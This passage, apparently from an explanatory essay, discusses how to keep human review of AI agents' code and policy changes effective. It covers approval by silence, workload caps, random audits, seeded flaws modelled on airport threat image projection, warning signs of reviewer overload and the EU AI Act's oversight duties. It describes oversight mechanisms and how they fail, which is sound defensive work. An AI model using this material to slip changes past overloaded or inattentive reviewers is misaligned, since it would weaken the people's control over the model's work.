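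Pausing the window when the reviewer is away takes little effort and is easy to justify. In the model, an absent reviewer has an *a* of zero, so approval by silence passes every flaw. Biggers raised the same problem with AUTOSEL's seven-day window.

A pause needs a limit, or the team will end up with a delay like the KVM fix's 50-day wait. When the limit is reached, the change should go to a deputy instead of merging. A calendar also shows only that someone is away, and an engineer at her desk with 160 unread changes may be no more use as a reviewer than one on vacation.

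A cap on volume deals with that case. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the EU already limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a stretch, although researchers know little about how performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss center for research on airport security, describes a study in which the share of prohibited items that screeners found began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. It dropped by 2% at first, then fell faster as the shift went on.

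Reading code is slower and more varied than inspecting bags, so a 20-minute limit would make little sense for code review. The broader lesson about workload is more likely to apply, since operators in the simulated strike missions also made most of their errors in the busy sessions.

A cap on a reviewer's workload should count reading time rather than pull requests, because people could get around a limit on pull requests by making each one larger. Changes above the cap must wait for review. If they merge by default, the cap reduces the reviewer's workload but lets unreviewed changes reach customers.

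### Random audits

In an audit, someone rereads a sample of changes after they have taken effect. The EDPS considers this practical when there are too many decisions to check individually, but notes that harm may already have happened and that errors outside the sample go undetected. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is less confident, and using the findings to improve the system and the operators' training.

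Audits are good for estimating how many flaws get through, but slow to detect that a reviewer has stopped reading. Suppose the shop uses approval by silence, and each week a senior colleague rereads 20 randomly chosen merged changes and finds every flaw in them. Over 13 weeks, he would find about 10 flaws if the engineer had been reading 60% of changes and about 12 if she had been reading 20%, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

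This is because she catches so few flaws to begin with. Under approval by silence, she lets through 76% of them in an ordinary week and 92% in an overloaded one, and these rates are hard to tell apart in a small sample. The share she catches falls by two thirds, from 24% to 8%, but an audit of merged changes doesn't measure that share directly.

### Seeded flaws

Airports measure that share with a system called *threat image projection*, which inserts stored images of bombs, guns and knives into X-rays of real passengers' bags. Regulators in many countries require it (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). The system records whether screeners spot the planted item and gives them immediate feedback.

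The largest analysis, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, covers 1,199,838 planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The target rate was 2.9% of bags. Buser and colleagues examined how many planted threats it takes to measure one person's performance, and whether the scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats.

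*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the threats were hard enough that screeners missed more than one in ten. That is adequate for a first impression, but for decisions that affect someone's job, the usual advice is at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

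A standard formula, which fitted the airport's data well, predicts how reliability grows with a longer test. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Starting from 0.7 at 100 planted threats, it takes about 170 to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9.

The scores also predicted how well screeners did in covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This analysis covered 1,184 tests of 474 screeners. Earlier evidence was less clear. A 2017 study by Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one data set and none in another.

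People may learn to recognize the fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images from a European airport. About one planted threat in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Screeners found these badly aligned threats slightly more often. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without these threats, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

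Real threats may be much harder to find than planted ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that baggage screeners' miss rates have been as high as 95%. Results from different tests and airports aren't directly comparable, but a team shouldn't assume it catches real flaws as often as planted ones. The catch rate for planted flaws is more useful for noticing changes in reviewers' performance.

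Seeding flaws works much better than an audit for that purpose. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, the shop would seed flaws in about six of its 200 weekly changes, or 75 in 13 weeks. If the seeded flaws were as hard to find as real ones, the engineer would object to about 18 of the 75 under ordinary conditions and about six when overloaded. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large. Scoring her as an individual would take longer, since she would need 17 weeks to see 100 seeded flaws and well over a year to see 390.

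Seeded flaws may also counter the low-prevalence effect by making flaws less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a set of laboratory experiments that tested seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. False alarms may be tolerable in code review if the agent can answer a mistaken objection in minutes.

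Nobody seems to have published results from a comparable program in code review. The closest is Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, but each person saw only one planted error, so the test measured the group rather than individual reviewers.

Under approval by silence, a flaw seeded in code would merge if the engineer missed it, whereas a fictional bomb in an X-ray image is harmless. The shop would therefore also need a separate block that stops seeded changes from merging whatever she does, and a list of those changes that she can't see. Airport screeners who spot a planted threat have to inspect the bag again without it. The engineer would likewise have to review the clean version of each seeded change, which adds to her workload.

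The best mistakes to plant are probably ones that agents have made. Once the shop has fixed the double discount, it could put the same error into a later change. An open-source project shouldn't plant security holes in public code, where someone might copy them before the project removes them.

### Signs that review is getting worse

A falling objection rate can mean that the reviewer is overloaded or that the changes contain fewer flaws. In the earlier queue example, objections under approval by silence drop from 2.4 a week to 0.8 if the engineer is overloaded. They drop by the same amount if she reads as much as before and the flaws in the agents' changes fall from ten a week to 3.3. When she is overloaded, 9.2 flaws a week get through, compared with 2.5 when the agents' changes have fewer flaws.

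Agreement rates have the same weakness. EDPS cites an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate doesn't show whether the officers trusted a good tool or had stopped thinking for themselves.

Several other measures would help a team tell the difference:

- the share of seeded flaws that reviewers catch, which is the most direct test
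- the share of changes that the responsible person opened before the deadline
- review time compared with the size and complexity of the change
- how often reviewers ask for more evidence about risky changes
- the number of serious flaws that audits find in merged changes

Mitchell and colleagues suggest versions of most of these. They see a warning sign when reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or when reviewers don't spend longer on more complex work. They also suggest that a reviewer who misses a seeded flaw could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

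The same paper warns that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and people will adapt to whatever an employer measures. An engineer whose bonus depends on review time can leave a change open without reading it. The shop would learn more from the figures if it used them to adjust her workload and kept them out of her performance review. Some airports do reward or penalize screeners for their scores, and a shop may be tempted to do the same with its reviewers.

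### A rule for code

A team should require explicit approval from a named person for changes to payments, personal data, access rights and anything else it can't easily undo. It can merge the rest by silence under these conditions:

- The change has passed its tests, and the team can reverse it quickly.
- A named reviewer has received a notice that states what will happen if she doesn't reply.
- The window pauses if she is away or her queue exceeds the cap.
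- The team seeds flaws among the changes and audits a sample after they merge.

Three working days is a reasonable time to wait for a reply before treating silence as approval, since most first replies in open-source projects arrived within hours. Software should sort the changes by the files they touch, because an agent's description of a change may be wrong. The double discount came from a rewrite of code that handles money, so this rule would have held that change until the engineer got back.

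The silent part of this rule arguably isn't review, since nobody reads any of the 150 lower-risk changes in the overloaded week of the queue example. The cap should stop such a week from ending in 150 unread merges, but only by making changes wait, and managers may not tolerate that for long. If they lift the cap, the team should record the unread changes as merged on tests alone, so that the next engineer who investigates a fault at least knows she may be the first person to read the code.

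### A rule for policies

AI-proposed policies need explicit approval in nearly all cases, because their errors are harder to test for and slower to reverse. An official who approves an AI-selected repeal should state in her own words which law the regulation conflicts with and why. If she leaves its row in the spreadsheet blank, the regulation should stay in force.

Approval by silence can still work for routine corrections, such as fixing a wrong office name or citing a new edition of a technical standard. Someone outside the office that wants the change should decide whether it is routine. A small quorum should read the text before the objection window opens, and one substantive objection should send it to the ordinary process. The agency should limit how many such texts it publishes at once, so that outsiders have time to read them.

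This rule favors existing regulations, including bad ones. People harmed by an outdated regulation could reasonably object that officials will leave repeals unanswered for years, just as governments left the early shipping amendments without enough acceptances. The best answer is to set the deadline for the official instead of the public, which prevents indefinite delay without treating neglect as consent. She would have to accept or reject the repeal, with reasons, by a certain date, and her manager would have to take over if she missed it.

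### A rule for safety fixes

A fixed objection window works badly for urgent fixes, as the case of the shop's security hole showed. If waiting would do more harm than a review would prevent, and the team can reverse the fix quickly, a named person on call should confirm that the fix blocks an input that used to trigger the flaw, then release it at once, preferably in stages. A second person should review it within a few days.

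A bad version of a library is hard to recall, so a maintainer should approve the fix before release, with a deputy ready to step in if the maintainer doesn't answer. An update that doesn't fix an urgent problem, like OpenAI's April 2025 change to GPT-4o, should go through ordinary review, even if its developers are eager to ship it.

The main danger is that teams will label too many changes urgent. For more than half of the major interim rules that GAO examined, American agencies never followed up, and a software team could neglect its later reviews in the same way. Someone other than the author of the fix should therefore confirm that it is urgent, and the team should publish how often it uses this route and how many of the later reviews are overdue. If overdue reviews accumulate, the team should lose access to the fast route until it has caught up.

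### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

For some AI systems, human oversight will also be a legal duty. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. The people responsible must be able, as appropriate, to

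- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Most code review probably falls outside Article 14, which concerns oversight of high-risk systems in use, not approval of every change to their code. A coding agent that edits an online shop's discount rules is unlikely to count as high-risk. The article matters more for systems such as a tool that screens job applicants. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, a company can't avoid the high-risk label by adding a reviewer, because human involvement doesn't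 change what the system is for.

Suppose the recruitment tool rejects applicants after two days unless a manager objects. A company could argue that this approval by silence satisfies Article 14 if the manager is competent, has time to read the cases and actually reads them. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, and she could override the tool or stop it.

The argument fails if the reviewer has 200 cases and no time to review them. She can object, but it is hard to call that effective oversight, and Article 26 requires her employer to give her the necessary support. Data protection law is also an obstacle because regulators treat a decision as automated if nobody considered it. Approval by silence could comply in some cases, but a company would need evidence that the silent reviewer had been paying attention. Records of which cases she opened and whether she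 caught deliberately seeded flaws would be better evidence than a passed deadline.

Silence isn't enough to approve a match from a remote biometric identification system, which can recognize people at a distance. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum uses where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

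The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself. Training about the bias had no effect in the earlier experiment with two-pilot crews. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias, and questions how courts could enforce a duty of awareness. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements, including what counts as effective oversight, to later guidelines.

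The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.
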